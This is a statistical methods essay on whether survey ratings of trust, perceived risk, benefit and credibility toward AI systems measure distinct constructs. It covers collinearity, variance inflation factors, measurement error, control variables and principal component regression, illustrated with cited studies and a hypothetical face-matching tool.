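A model with several factors can fit best even when people have a strong general attitude. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, the first of the four factors explained 41% of the variance in the answers and the second only 8%. Yet the HTMT between competence trust and perceived risk was only 0.60, well below the usual cut-offs. If every pair of the four ratings had a correlation of 0.7, ignoring sign and after correction for unreliability, one general attitude could explain 70% of the reliable variance in each rating,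 and the other 30% would be specific to that rating. Both accounts would then be partly right, and a researcher would need to know whether the specific part is large enough to study.

When a study measures risk and benefit with one question each, neither HTMT nor a comparison of factor models can show whether the two are distinct. Both methods need several items per construct to separate what the items share from random error.

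### A survey of 123 chatbot users

In *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked 123 Americans how much they trusted AI chatbots, how fair they thought the chatbots were and how likely they thought the chatbots were to produce various harmful outputs. Factor analysis divided trust into three parts, risk into three and fairness into two. They concluded that people do not treat trust, fairness or risk as a single concept.

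They analysed each questionnaire separately, however, so the analysis could not show whether trust, fairness and risk are distinct from one another. A joint analysis would have needed more people. The questionnaires had 34 items in total, and the researchers aimed for ten participants per item, which would mean 340 participants. Their published correlations do allow a comparison like Campbell and Fiske's:

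| | Trust: benevolence | Trust: reliability | Trust: low personal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust: benevolence | – | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Trust: reliability | 0.65 | – | 0.55 |
| Fairness of decisions | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Risk of misinformation | −0.57 | −0.63 | −0.51 |
| Risk of discrimination | −0.51 | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| Risk of offensive language | −0.34 | −0.29 | −0.28 |

The three parts of trust correlate with each other at 0.56 on average, and with fairness of decisions at 0.65. The three are meant to measure different parts of trust, so the higher correlation with fairness is less damaging than it would be if they were meant to measure the same thing. But it gives little reason to group them and leave fairness out. The fairness items include accuracy and honest explanations, which many people would consider reasons for trust.

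Some perceived risks are much more closely related to trust than others. Ratings of the risk of misinformation share 40% of their variance with trust in the chatbot's reliability, while ratings of the risk of offensive language share only 8%. This makes sense because a chatbot that often gives false information is unreliable, whereas one that swears may still be accurate. A single general attitude would not easily explain the difference, and random error doesn't explain it either, since the two risk scores are about equally reliable.

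The researchers also sorted participants into three groups with similar answers. Two of the groups, with 44 and 42 people, had similar levels of trust, but one saw significantly more risk than the other. This is further evidence against a single attitude, though the sample was small and some measures of fit favoured five groups. *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, by Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, describes an earlier pilot with 122 people in which the risk items could reasonably be treated as either one factor or three.

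### Similar risk but different trust

Even a very high correlation does not prove that two ratings measure the same thing. Children's age and height are strongly correlated, but a diet that stunts growth changes only height. If something changes trust without changing perceived risk to match, or the reverse, the two are not the same. The videos that Scharowski and colleagues showed their participants had this effect:

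| Video | Risk (0–100) | Trust (1–7) | Distrust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot | 8 | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Good vehicle | 39 | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Bad chatbot | 46 | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Bad vehicle | 89 | 2.06 | 4.95 |

Risk ratings for the good vehicle and the bad chatbot differed by only 0.2 standard deviations, but their trust ratings differed by 1.6. People may reasonably trust a car that drives well and still think driving is risky. They may distrust a chatbot that gets simple sums wrong without expecting it to hurt anyone.

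The two bad systems show the opposite pattern, with almost the same trust ratings but very different risk ratings. Trust was near the bottom of its scale for both, which could have hidden a real difference in trust. But distrust was also about the same for both, and its ratings were not near either end of the scale. Average trust and average risk still correlate at about −0.80 across the four videos, so someone who saw only this correlation might conclude that the two ratings were interchangeable.

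People may have understood "risky" in different ways, which weakens this comparison. Risk ratings of the bad chatbot had a standard deviation of 38, out of a possible maximum of about 50. Many people must have rated it close to 0 or close to 100, so the average of 46 does not mean most people saw a moderate risk.

A bigger limitation is that participants rated the risk of the scenario in the video, not the risk of using the system. Driving in city traffic is dangerous whoever is driving. The results therefore show that trust differs from a judgement of what is at stake, which is close to what Mayer and colleagues call risk. Salehi and colleagues asked how risky it was to use Facewise for the task, and the answer may depend much more on trust.

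Researchers could test this with Facewise by telling a random half of the officers that a colleague will check every match before a passenger goes through. Using Facewise should then seem less risky to those officers, but they would have no new reason to trust its recommendations. If their trust rose as much as their perceived risk fell, the two questions would probably be measuring the same attitude. If only perceived risk changed, the questions would be measuring different things, even if the answers correlated strongly among officers given the same information.

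### Two errors with names

The jingle fallacy is the assumption that two measures are about the same thing because they have the same name. For example, "perceived risk" meant the danger of a scenario for Scharowski and colleagues, the likelihood of harmful outputs for Tolsdorf and colleagues, and the danger of following investment advice for Reani and colleagues. Trust and risk may therefore be closely related in one of these studies and almost unrelated in another without the results contradicting each other.

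The jangle fallacy is the opposite error, assuming that two measures are about different things because they have different names. *Read My Lips* (2025) describes the spread of near-identical constructs as a threat to the future of work psychology, and research on AI has the same problem. Four of the five "perceived risk" items in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* also appear among the negative items on the Jian scale. Jian and colleagues reverse-score these items and count them as trust, while Scharowski and colleagues count them as distrust.

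A researcher who measured trust with all 12 Jian items and risk with these five would find a negative correlation even if people's answers to different items were unrelated. The four shared items alone would produce a correlation of −4 / √(12 × 5), or about −0.52. Readers could mistake this for evidence that people who trust AI see less risk in it.

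## What do correlated ratings do to a multiple regression?

If a researcher enters all four ratings into one regression to predict officers' willingness to use Facewise again, each coefficient becomes less certain the more strongly the ratings correlate. This problem is called collinearity. Random error in the ratings causes a more serious problem, because it can make a rating that has no effect look influential.

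### Where the variance inflation factor comes from

If the researcher repeated the study with new officers, the coefficient of trust would come out differently each time. Its variance over many repetitions is

Var(*b*) = *σ*² / [(1 − *R*²) × *S*].

Here *σ*² is the variance in willingness that the regression leaves unexplained, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between the officers' trust scores and their average. *R*² is the share of the variance in trust that the other three ratings explain. The square root of Var(*b*) is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

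To see where 1 − *R*² comes from, predict each officer's trust from the other three ratings and subtract the prediction from the actual score. The coefficient of trust in the full regression equals the slope of willingness on these remainders. With a single predictor, the variance of a slope is *σ*² divided by the predictor's sum of squares, and the remainders have a sum of squares of (1 − *R*²) × *S*. If trust were unrelated to the other ratings, *R*² would be 0 and the variance would be *σ*²/*S*. Dividing the actual variance by this one gives the variance inflation factor:

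VIF = 1 / (1 − *R*²).

Each rating has its own *R*² and so its own VIF. If every pair of the four ratings correlates at *r* (after reverse-scoring risk), each *R*² is 3*r*² / (1 + 2*r*). The last column of the table shows the 95% confidence interval for a coefficient of 0.25 in a study of 146 officers, assuming that all scores have a standard deviation of 1 and that the ratings together explain half the variance in willingness.

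| Correlation | *R*² | VIF | Standard error multiplied by | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 to 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.60 | 1.3 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 2.58 | 1.6 | 0.06 to 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 7.57 | 2.75 | −0.07 to 0.57 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the researcher would need about 1,070 officers to be as precise as with 146 officers and uncorrelated ratings.

Small studies with many correlated ratings can easily mislead readers about which rating matters. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh how much they trusted ChatGPT and had them rate it on seven qualities. The risk rating measured how well ChatGPT seemed to comply with ethical standards, so a high score was favourable.

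| Quality | Correlation with trust | Coefficient with all seven in the regression | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 0.55 | 0.34 | below 0.001 |
| Transparency | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Ease of use | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Ethical compliance | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Predictability | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Reputation | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.95 |
| Human-likeness | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.93 |

Transparency, ease of use and ethical compliance correlate equally with trust, but only ethical compliance has a statistically significant coefficient. The study gives no good reason to rank ethical compliance above ease of use, though Bouyzourn and Birch call ethical compliance one of the two strongest predictors and describe transparency and ease of use as secondary. The *p*-value for ease of use implies a confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.35, which includes the coefficient of 0.19 for ethical compliance.

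### What collinearity does not do

Collinearity makes coefficient estimates less precise, but it does not bias them. Vanhove (2021), in *Collinearity isn't a disease that needs curing*, simulated 10,000 samples of 50 observations with two predictors that correlated at 0.98. The true coefficient of the first predictor was 0.4. Individual estimates often had the wrong sign, but their average was 0.4. The confidence intervals were wide enough to contain the true value as often as they should.

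Collinearity also doesn't spoil predictions for new people from the same population. When the estimated coefficient for trust is too large, the one for credibility is usually too small. Officers who are high on one rating tend to be high on the other, so the two errors largely cancel. With two predictors that correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the sum of their coefficients is less than half that of either coefficient. Predictions become unreliable if the ratings stop moving together, as they might if news of a data leak lowered trust in Facewise without making its matches less believable.

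Correlated ratings also do no harm when they are outcomes. Suppose half the officers use a version of Facewise that explains its recommendations, and the researcher compares their four ratings with those of the other officers. The VIF doesn't apply, because the only predictor is the version of the program. However, because the ratings are correlated, four favourable differences are weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

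A regression with correlated predictors can explain a lot of variance even when none of its coefficients is significant. In one of Vanhove's simulated datasets, neither predictor had a significant coefficient, but the two together were clearly related to the outcome (*p* = 0.001). A researcher could conclude from these data that at least one predictor mattered, but not which one.

Vanhove regards collinearity as a lack of information, which is unfortunate for researchers who want to separate the predictors' effects. They can get more information by recruiting more people, by measuring other things that explain the outcome, or by designing a study in which the predictors vary separately. For instance, telling a random half of the officers that a colleague will check every match might change perceived risk but not trust. Dropping a rating or averaging several provides no new information and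 changes what the regression estimates.

### Cut-offs for the VIF

Many researchers treat a VIF above 5 or 10 as a sign of serious trouble. A VIF of 5 means that the other predictors account for 80% of a rating's variance, and a VIF of 10 means 90%. With four equally correlated ratings, each would have a VIF of 5 at a correlation of about 0.85 and a VIF of 10 at about 0.92.

AI studies set different limits on the VIF. *Self-Reported AI Usage for Learning in Computer Science Education* (2026) sets it at 10, and Hannig and colleagues set it at 3.3. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), a study of people using DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China, sets no VIF limit but treats correlations below 0.7 as enough to rule out problems. That rule can miss even perfect collinearity. If a researcher enters three uncorrelated parts of trust and their average, the average correlates at only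 0.58 with each part, but the regression has no unique solution.

O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, argues against fixed limits on the VIF because a coefficient's variance also depends on sample size and unexplained variance. He compares two hypothetical regressions using *t*, the coefficient divided by its standard error, which usually has to exceed about 2 for the coefficient to be significant. The first has a VIF of 1.25, explains 40% of the variance in the outcome and includes 100 people, with a *t* of 3.00. The second has a VIF of 20 but explains 90% of the variance and includes 397 people. For a coefficient of the same size, its *t* is 3.67, so it estimates the coefficient more precisely despite its higher VIF.

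O'Brien is right about the principle, but ratings rarely explain 90% of the variance in what people do or intend. If the second regression explained only 40%, like the first, *t* would fall to 1.5. A high VIF is therefore more likely to cause trouble in questionnaire research than his example suggests. A large sample can offset a high VIF. The first of four simulated datasets in *Collinearity four more times* (2024), a statistics blog post, has 1,000 observations and two predictors with a VIF of about 26. Their true coefficients are 1 and 0, and the standard error is only about 0.11, small enough to distinguish the two effects.

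The VIF can also change when a coefficient and its standard error do not. Reani and colleagues tested whether the link between an AI adviser's human-likeness and perceived risk depended on people's financial knowledge by adding the product of human-likeness and knowledge to the regression. The product had a VIF of 14.68, which fell to 1.02 after they subtracted the averages from both ratings before multiplying them. This subtraction changes neither the product's coefficient nor its standard error, so the higher VIF was no reason to worry about the estimate.

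O'Brien also notes that a high VIF is no reason to dismiss a significant coefficient, because the standard error already includes the effect of collinearity. If a coefficient isn't significant, a high VIF may explain why. Pitts and Motamedi found no significant direct relationship between students' trust in chatbots and their intention to use them, and VIFs in their study went up to 5.2. With a VIF that high, 229 students and 70% of the variance explained, the standard error would be roughly 0.08, so an estimate near zero could not rule out a true coefficient of 0.15.

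Vanhove goes further and says that researchers should not check for collinearity at all, because the confidence intervals already show how uncertain the estimates are. The intervals do show this, but researchers can still use the VIF to help explain a wide interval and plan how many people the next study needs.

A low VIF is weak evidence that ratings measure different things rather than share the effects of a questionnaire's format. Hannig and colleagues took their low VIFs as evidence against a dominant source of common method variance. But suppose people's answering habits produced 70% of the variance in each of four ratings, and the ratings were otherwise unrelated. Every pair of ratings would correlate at 0.7, yet each rating would have a VIF of only 2.58, below the limit of 3.3.

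A low VIF doesn't guarantee that significant coefficients reflect real effects, either. *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?* (Kalnins and Praitis Hill, 2023) shows that leaving out a relevant variable can bias the coefficients of correlated predictors in opposite directions, and that the omission also lowers the VIF. For example, suppose only enthusiasm for technology affects willingness to use Facewise, with a coefficient of 0.5. Enthusiasm correlates at 0.4 with trust and 0.2 with credibility, which correlate with each other at 0.7. If the researcher doesn't measure enthusiasm, trust gets a coefficient of 0.25 and credibility one of −0.08, although neither has any effect and the VIF is only 1.96. *Additional caution regarding rules of thumb for variance inflation factors* (2024), by the same researchers, confirms that high VIFs can be harmless, but only if the regression includes all the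 relevant variables.

### When two ratings measure one attitude badly

Random error in the ratings has a similar effect to leaving out a variable, because controlling for a noisy score does not fully control for the construct behind it. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and in their simulated data the relationship disappeared once they controlled for the recorded temperature. They then replaced the recorded temperature with people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40. In 92% of 10,000 simulations, ice cream sales seemed to predict deaths even with perceived heat held constant.

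The four ratings could produce the same kind of false result. Suppose officers have only one general attitude to Facewise, which correlates at 0.5 with their willingness to use it. The trust and credibility scores both measure this attitude with a reliability of 0.8, and their errors are unrelated. The two scores then correlate with each other at 0.8, and each correlates with willingness at 0.5 × √0.8, or 0.447. With two predictors, the standardised coefficient of trust (the coefficient when all scores have a standard deviation of 1) is

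(0.447 − 0.8 × 0.447) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.25.

Credibility has the same coefficient. With 500 officers, the standard error is about 0.066 and *t* is about 3.8, so both coefficients would normally be significant. A researcher might conclude that trust and credibility contribute separately, even though both measure the same attitude.

Both scores have nonzero coefficients because each helps to correct the other's errors. Among officers with the same trust score, those with higher credibility scores probably have a slightly better opinion of Facewise than we would predict from trust alone. Adding credibility therefore improves the prediction in the same way that adding a few more trust items would.

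Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that, with the same correlation and reliabilities, both coefficients would be significant in more than 65% of studies with 300 people. With 500, the figure would be roughly 93%. Larger samples reduce the uncertainty that collinearity causes, but they make this false conclusion more likely. The VIF in the example is 2.78, so applying the usual cut-offs would not reveal the problem.

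Unequal reliability can shift the apparent effect from one construct to another. In a hypothetical study, perceived risk alone affects willingness, and the two correlate at 0.5 after risk is reverse-scored. Trust has no effect of its own but correlates with reverse-scored risk at 0.8. A 12-item scale measures trust with a reliability of 0.94, while a single question measures risk with a reliability of 0.57. The regression would then give trust a coefficient of 0.25 and risk one of 0.23. Trust would seem slightly more important because the researcher measured it with more questions, and with 146 officers its coefficient would usually be significant.

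Single questions are especially likely to cause this problem. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false results are usually most common when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7. Below that range the scores barely predict anything, and above it the regression can control for the construct properly.

They also tested the argument on real data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. They used both questionnaires' scores for the same trait, such as extraversion, to predict 60 groups of everyday behaviours. In ordinary regressions, both scores often predicted behaviour independently. In models that allowed for measurement error, this almost never happened for extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, the three traits that psychologists consider the same in both questionnaires.

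Two significant coefficients are therefore weak evidence that trust and credibility are different constructs. The mistake is more obvious when the two predictors are questionnaires meant to measure the same construct. O'Brien gives the example of predicting students' grades from two tests of academic achievement, which amounts to asking how achievement relates to grades with achievement held constant. A regression that included both the Jian scale and TAIGHA's trust score could have the same problem.

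### Why a coefficient can change sign

If two scores measure a single attitude with unrelated errors, their expected coefficients have the same sign once risk is reverse-scored. Opposite signs therefore need another explanation. With two predictors, the standardised coefficient of credibility is

(*r*₁ − *r*₁₂ × *r*₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²),

where *r*₁ is the correlation of credibility with the outcome, *r*₂ that of trust with the outcome, and *r*₁₂ the correlation between credibility and trust. If credibility correlates with willingness at 0.3, trust with willingness at 0.5, and the two ratings with each other at 0.7, the coefficient of credibility is (0.3 − 0.35) / 0.51, or −0.10. Officers who find Facewise more credible are more willing to use it, but among officers with equal trust they are slightly less willing.

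Such a result can be real, but it depends on a small difference between 0.30 and 0.35. With 146 officers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.30 to 0.10, so the sign would be uncertain.

The Chinese survey in *Beyond Risk Reduction* has a similar change of sign. People who believed that automated systems have integrity saw slightly more risk in AI. With knowledge of AI and the other parts of trust held constant, the coefficient for integrity was −0.02 and not significant. This does not show that belief in a system's integrity reduces perceived risk. Knowledge of AI, or a habit of agreeing with survey statements, may have raised the ratings of both integrity and risk.

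Reani and colleagues reported that affective trust (in the adviser's warmth and goodwill) was associated with slightly higher perceived risk of its recommendation after they controlled for cognitive trust (in its competence), perceived human-likeness and basic personal characteristics. Each additional point of affective trust went with 0.105 more points of perceived risk on a 7-point scale, a barely significant result (*p* = 0.048). The controls did not change the sign, since the simple correlation between affective trust and risk was already positive, at 0.08.

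Taken literally, this coefficient means that among people who consider the adviser equally competent and equally human, those who find it warmer see a little more risk in its advice. Reani and colleagues suggest that friendliness without competence may seem like salesmanship, which is plausible. But people who said they knew more about finance reported both more affective trust and more perceived risk. When the regression included financial knowledge, the coefficient fell to 0.075 and was no longer significant, although it was significant in some other versions of the analysis. Collinearity was not the cause, as the VIF for affective trust was only 1.79. The relationship was so weak that its significance depended on the choice of control variables.

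### What "trust with credibility held constant" means

The coefficient of trust is based on comparisons between different officers with equal credibility ratings. That doesn't mean anyone could raise one officer's trust without changing that officer's credibility rating. If officers trust Facewise because they believe its results, a designer may be unable to change one without the other.

A regression removes from the trust rating everything it shares with credibility, benefit and risk, and the remainder is also hard to interpret. It might include belief in the developer's good intentions, a general readiness to trust, or familiarity with the program, and it will certainly include random error. If all four ratings correlate at 0.7 and the trust score has a reliability of 0.90, error makes up 10% of the variance in the score but 26% of the variance in the remainder. If the ratings correlate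 at 0.9, error makes up 76% of the variance in the remainder.

Vanhove describes a similar misreading in research on language learning. A regression predicting writing skill might give age a negative coefficient, even though older children in the sample write better than younger ones. The coefficient only means that older children do worse than younger children with the same vocabulary, motivation and earlier exposure to the language. Someone who wants to know whether older children write better should not control for vocabulary, however weakly it correlates with age.

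### When controlling removes part of the effect

Whether to control for a rating depends on what causes what. Suppose trust correlates with perceived usefulness at 0.6, usefulness with willingness at 0.5, and trust with willingness at 0.3. With usefulness held constant, the coefficient of trust is exactly 0. Two different situations would produce these figures:

- Finding Facewise useful makes officers both trust it and want to use it. Trust has no effect on willingness, and controlling for usefulness correctly shows this.
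- Trust makes officers find Facewise useful, which makes them want to use it. Raising trust by one standard deviation would raise willingness by 0.3, but controlling for usefulness hides the whole effect.

The regression is identical in both cases, so the data alone cannot show which is right. For example, *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* (2026) surveyed 1,254 university students and staff and found that perceived usefulness was the strongest predictor of trust in AI, with a standardised coefficient of 0.40. In a second regression, which held usefulness and other ratings constant, trust predicted how intensively people used AI with a coefficient of only 0.11. If people use AI more because trust makes it seem useful, 0.11 understates the effect of trust. But the first regression also included use as a predictor of trust, again with a coefficient of 0.11, and neither result shows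 whether trust or use comes first.

Pitts and Motamedi assumed that trust makes chatbots seem more useful. They estimated trust's direct relationship with students' intentions separately from its indirect relationship through usefulness and ease of use. Only the indirect relationship was significant. Someone who reported only the direct coefficient might conclude that trust doesn't matter. But the indirect coefficient describes an effect of trust only if Pitts and Motamedi's assumption is correct, and all the ratings came from a single survey.

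Controlling for a correlated rating can also make an effect look larger. In the study by Reani and colleagues, each additional point of perceived human-likeness was associated with 0.084 more points of perceived risk, or 0.154 more when cognitive trust (belief in the adviser's competence) was held constant. The figures differ because each point of human-likeness was also associated with 0.218 more points of cognitive trust, and each point of cognitive trust with 0.320 fewer points of risk. Multiplying these gives −0.070, the part that controlling for cognitive trust removes (0.154 − 0.070 = 0.084). If these figures reflect causes, a designer who wants to know how a more human adviser would change perceived risk overall needs the 0.084. The 0.154 applies only if cognitive trust stays the same.

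Controlling for a rating can even make unrelated variables seem related. Suppose officers rate Facewise's benefit at the end of a session, and they rate it highly if they trusted Facewise from the start or if it corrected many of their mistakes. Among officers who give the same benefit rating, those who started with less trust will tend to have had more mistakes corrected. Initial trust and corrected mistakes will then seem negatively related, even if they are unrelated across all officers.

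## How do principal components replace correlated ratings?

Principal component analysis turns correlated ratings into uncorrelated weighted sums called principal components. Ratings of trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and credibility produce four components, but researchers usually keep only the one or two that vary most between people. They then use these components as predictors in the regression instead of the original ratings, as Salehi and colleagues did.

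### Calculating the components

The researcher first reverse-scores risk, so that a high score is favourable on all four ratings. They then standardise each rating by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives every rating an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Standardising matters because components depend on the units of measurement, as Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) explain in *Principal component analysis*. The officers rated trust from 1 to 7 and risk from 1 to 5, so without this step trust would probably count for more just because its scale is longer.

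The next step is to calculate the correlations between all the ratings. Suppose they are as follows:

| | Trust | Benefit | Credibility | Reversed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Benefit | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Credibility | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Reversed risk | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

The first component is the weighted sum of the four ratings with the largest variance. Larger weights would always increase the variance, so the squares of the four weights have to add up to 1. The variance of a weighted sum is the total of the 16 numbers in the matrix after each is multiplied by the weights of its row and column. With a weight of 0.5 for every rating, the variance is 2.65. The largest possible variance is 2.685, with weights of 0.534 each for trust, benefit and credibility and 0.380 for reversed risk.

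These four weights are an eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and 2.685 is its eigenvalue. This means that multiplying the matrix by the weights gives the same weights again, each 2.685 times as large. For the trust row,

1 × 0.534 + 0.7 × 0.534 + 0.7 × 0.534 + 0.4 × 0.380 = 1.434 = 2.685 × 0.534.

Each later component has the largest variance possible for a weighted sum that doesn't correlate with the earlier ones. A computer finds all four at once:

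| Weight | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.534 | −0.220 | 0.707 | 0.408 |
| Benefit | 0.534 | −0.220 | 0 | −0.816 |
| Credibility | 0.534 | −0.220 | −0.707 | 0.408 |
| Reversed risk | 0.380 | 0.925 | 0 | 0 |
| Eigenvalue (variance) | 2.685 | 0.715 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Share of total variance | 67% | 18% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

The eigenvalues add up to 4 because each of the four standardised ratings has a variance of 1. Components 1 and 2 together account for 85% of the total variance.

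Component 1 is close to a plain average of the four ratings and correlates with that average at 0.998. Component 2 is high for officers who see less risk than their other ratings would suggest. Component 3 compares trust with credibility, and component 4 compares benefit with trust and credibility. Because components 3 and 4 have the same variance, a different pair of comparisons, such as one that starts by comparing trust with benefit, would do equally well. The signs are also arbitrary, as Jolliffe and Cadima point out. A program might print component 1 with four negative weights, and then a high score would mean an unfavourable opinion.

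To get an officer's component scores, the researcher multiplies the officer's standardised ratings by the weights. Suppose an officer is one standard deviation above average on trust, half a standard deviation above on benefit, average on credibility and one standard deviation below average on reversed risk. The score on component 1 is

0.534 × 1 + 0.534 × 0.5 + 0.534 × 0 + 0.380 × (−1) = 0.42,

and the score on component 2 is −1.25. Dividing by the components' standard deviations (the square roots of 2.685 and 0.715) puts the officer 0.26 standard deviations above average on the first and 1.48 below on the second. This officer likes Facewise slightly more than most but sees much more risk in it than the other ratings would suggest.

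### Using the components in a regression

Suppose that only trust affects officers' willingness to use Facewise again. When all the scores are standardised, trust has a coefficient of 0.5 and the other three ratings have coefficients of 0. In a regression on all four components, the expected coefficients are 0.267, −0.110, 0.354 and 0.204.

To convert these back, the researcher multiplies each component's coefficient by the weight of the rating in that component, and adds the results. For trust, this gives

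0.267 × 0.534 + (−0.110) × (−0.220) + 0.354 × 0.707 + 0.204 × 0.408 = 0.50.

Keeping all the components always gives the same answer as an ordinary regression, as van der Veen (2023), in *A note on the variance in principal component regression*, shows. The results change only when the researcher drops some of them:

| Coefficient | All four components | Components 1 and 2 | Component 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
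| Trust | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Benefit | 0 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Credibility | 0 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Reversed risk | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Variance in willingness explained | 25% | 20% | 19% |

Using two components spreads the effect of trust equally over trust, benefit and credibility. The three ratings have equal weights within each component, so no combination of the two components can give them different coefficients.

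The estimate from two components also looks misleadingly precise. In a study of 146 officers, the 95% confidence interval for the coefficient of trust would run from about 0.28 to 0.72 in an ordinary regression, and from about 0.11 to 0.23 with two components. The second interval is much narrower but doesn't contain the true value of 0.5.

If trust, benefit and credibility had equal effects, the two components would give the right coefficients, with intervals about a quarter as wide as those of an ordinary regression. *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression* (Green and Romanov, 2024) shows more generally that the method's error depends on how well the components line up with the true effects. Comparing the explained variance with and without the dropped components is a useful check. With 146 officers, a fall from 25% to 20% would be statistically significant (*p*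 ≈ 0.01).

Dropping components can even make the estimates less precise. Van der Veen used seven predictors, including total output and fuel price, to explain the costs of 158 American electricity companies. In an ordinary regression, total output had a coefficient of 0.83 and a standard error of 0.015. With only the first three components, the coefficient was 0.084 and the standard error was 0.022. The dropped components had explained much of the difference in costs between the companies, so leaving them out increased the unexplained variance.

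One advantage of principal components is that they are uncorrelated, so each has a VIF of 1 and its coefficient stays the same whichever other components are in the regression. Another is that using two components instead of four ratings means fewer tests. If no predictor has any effect, four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result, compared with 10% for two.

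The separate effects of the ratings are as hard to estimate with principal components as without them. With a fixed sample size and unexplained variance, the standard error of a component's coefficient is inversely proportional to the square root of the component's eigenvalue. The standard errors for components 3 and 4, which compare trust, benefit and credibility with one another, are therefore three times as large as for component 1.

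### When a small component matters

Components 1 and 2 keep 85% of the total variance. They keep all of the variance in reversed risk and 80% of the variance in each of the other ratings, but the missing 20% is what distinguishes trust, benefit and credibility from each other. If two officers see the same risk, one with standardised scores of 1 for trust, 0 for benefit and −1 for credibility gets the same two component scores as one with 0 for all three.

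The outcome may depend on such a difference. For example, officers who find Facewise useful but don't trust it may be the most likely to double-check its recommendations. If benefit had a coefficient of 0.5 and trust had a coefficient of −0.5 for predicting double-checking, an ordinary regression would explain 15% of the variance in double-checking. Components 1 and 2 would explain none of it, because benefit and trust have equal weights in both components and their effects cancel out.

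*A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) gives a similar example from meteorology. The height of the lowest clouds depends on humidity, which is related to the difference between the air temperature and the dew point (the temperature at which the air would be saturated). The two temperatures usually rise and fall together, so their difference varies little and ends up in a low-variance component. In data from Cardiff Airport, the last component carried only 0.4% of the variance but was easily the best predictor of cloud height. Another of Jolliffe's examples used ten weather variables to predict the start of the monsoon, and the most important components were the eighth, the second and the tenth.

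Statisticians have long disagreed about how often an outcome depends on the least important component. Cook (2007), in *Fisher Lecture*, recounts that David Cox saw no logical reason in 1968 why this shouldn't happen. In 1977, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey replied that someone malicious could always invent such an outcome, but that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean", a phrase they took from Einstein. They saw an advantage in choosing components without looking at the outcome, because this prevents researchers from picking whatever happens to predict it in one sample. R. A. Fisher had warned against that practice in 1924, when writing about weather and wheat yields.

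Later mathematical work partly supports Mosteller and Tukey. *On principal components and regression* (Artemiou and Li, 2009) explains why outcomes often correlate most strongly with the leading components. A component's correlation with the outcome is proportional to its coefficient times its standard deviation. If the ratings' effects are random, so that no component tends to have a larger coefficient than another, the components with larger standard deviations will usually correlate more strongly with the outcome. In the Facewise example, component 1 would correlate with the outcome more strongly than component 3 about 79% of the time. *On principal components regression with Hilbertian predictors* (Jones and Artemiou, 2018) extends the result to more complex predictors, such as curves.

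Díaz-Pachón, Rao and Dazard (2014), in *On the explanatory power of principal components*, compare components with the original variables instead. They prove that a randomly chosen outcome has at least a 50% chance of being more closely related to a given component than to a given original variable, and that this chance approaches 68% as the number of variables grows. But researchers don't choose outcomes at random; they measure trust because they expect it to affect willingness. In the earlier example, where only trust has an effect, trust correlates with willingness at 0.50 and component 1 at 0.44.

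Dropping the small components is therefore reasonable when the goal is to predict willingness, although it could make the predictions worse and is unnecessary with only four ratings. It cannot help find out whether trust, benefit or credibility matters most, because with these correlations the dropped components contain all the evidence about that.

### Choosing how many to keep

The simplest rule is to keep enough components to reach a chosen share of the variance. Jolliffe and Cadima describe 70% as a common but subjective cut-off. Another popular rule is to keep every component with an eigenvalue of at least 1. *Finding the magic number* (2008), an article from the British Psychological Society, explains that each component kept should carry at least as much variance as a single variable. A researcher can also plot the eigenvalues from largest to smallest (a scree plot) and keep the components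 that come before the line levels off.

Even unrelated items produce some eigenvalues above 1 by chance. With 100 people and 20 unrelated items, the largest is about 1.9 on average. Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, accounts for this. A program generates many random datasets with the same numbers of people and items as the real one, but with no true correlations. The researcher keeps the first component if its eigenvalue is larger than the average first eigenvalue in the random data, then compares the second eigenvalues, and so on, stopping when a real eigenvalue is no larger than the corresponding random average.

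The rules disagree about the Facewise example with 146 officers:

| Rule | Components kept | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the variance | 2 | Component 1 carries only 67% |
| Eigenvalue of at least 1 | 1 | The second eigenvalue is 0.715 |
| Scree plot | 1 or 2 | The largest drop comes after the first, but the line is flat only from the third |
| Parallel analysis | 1 | The averages for random data are about 1.2 and slightly above 1 |

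The number of components kept determines whether perceived risk has a component largely to itself. Real studies face the same conflict. *New Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* (2017) kept two components in one example, even though the second eigenvalue was just below 1, because together they carried more than 95% of the variance.

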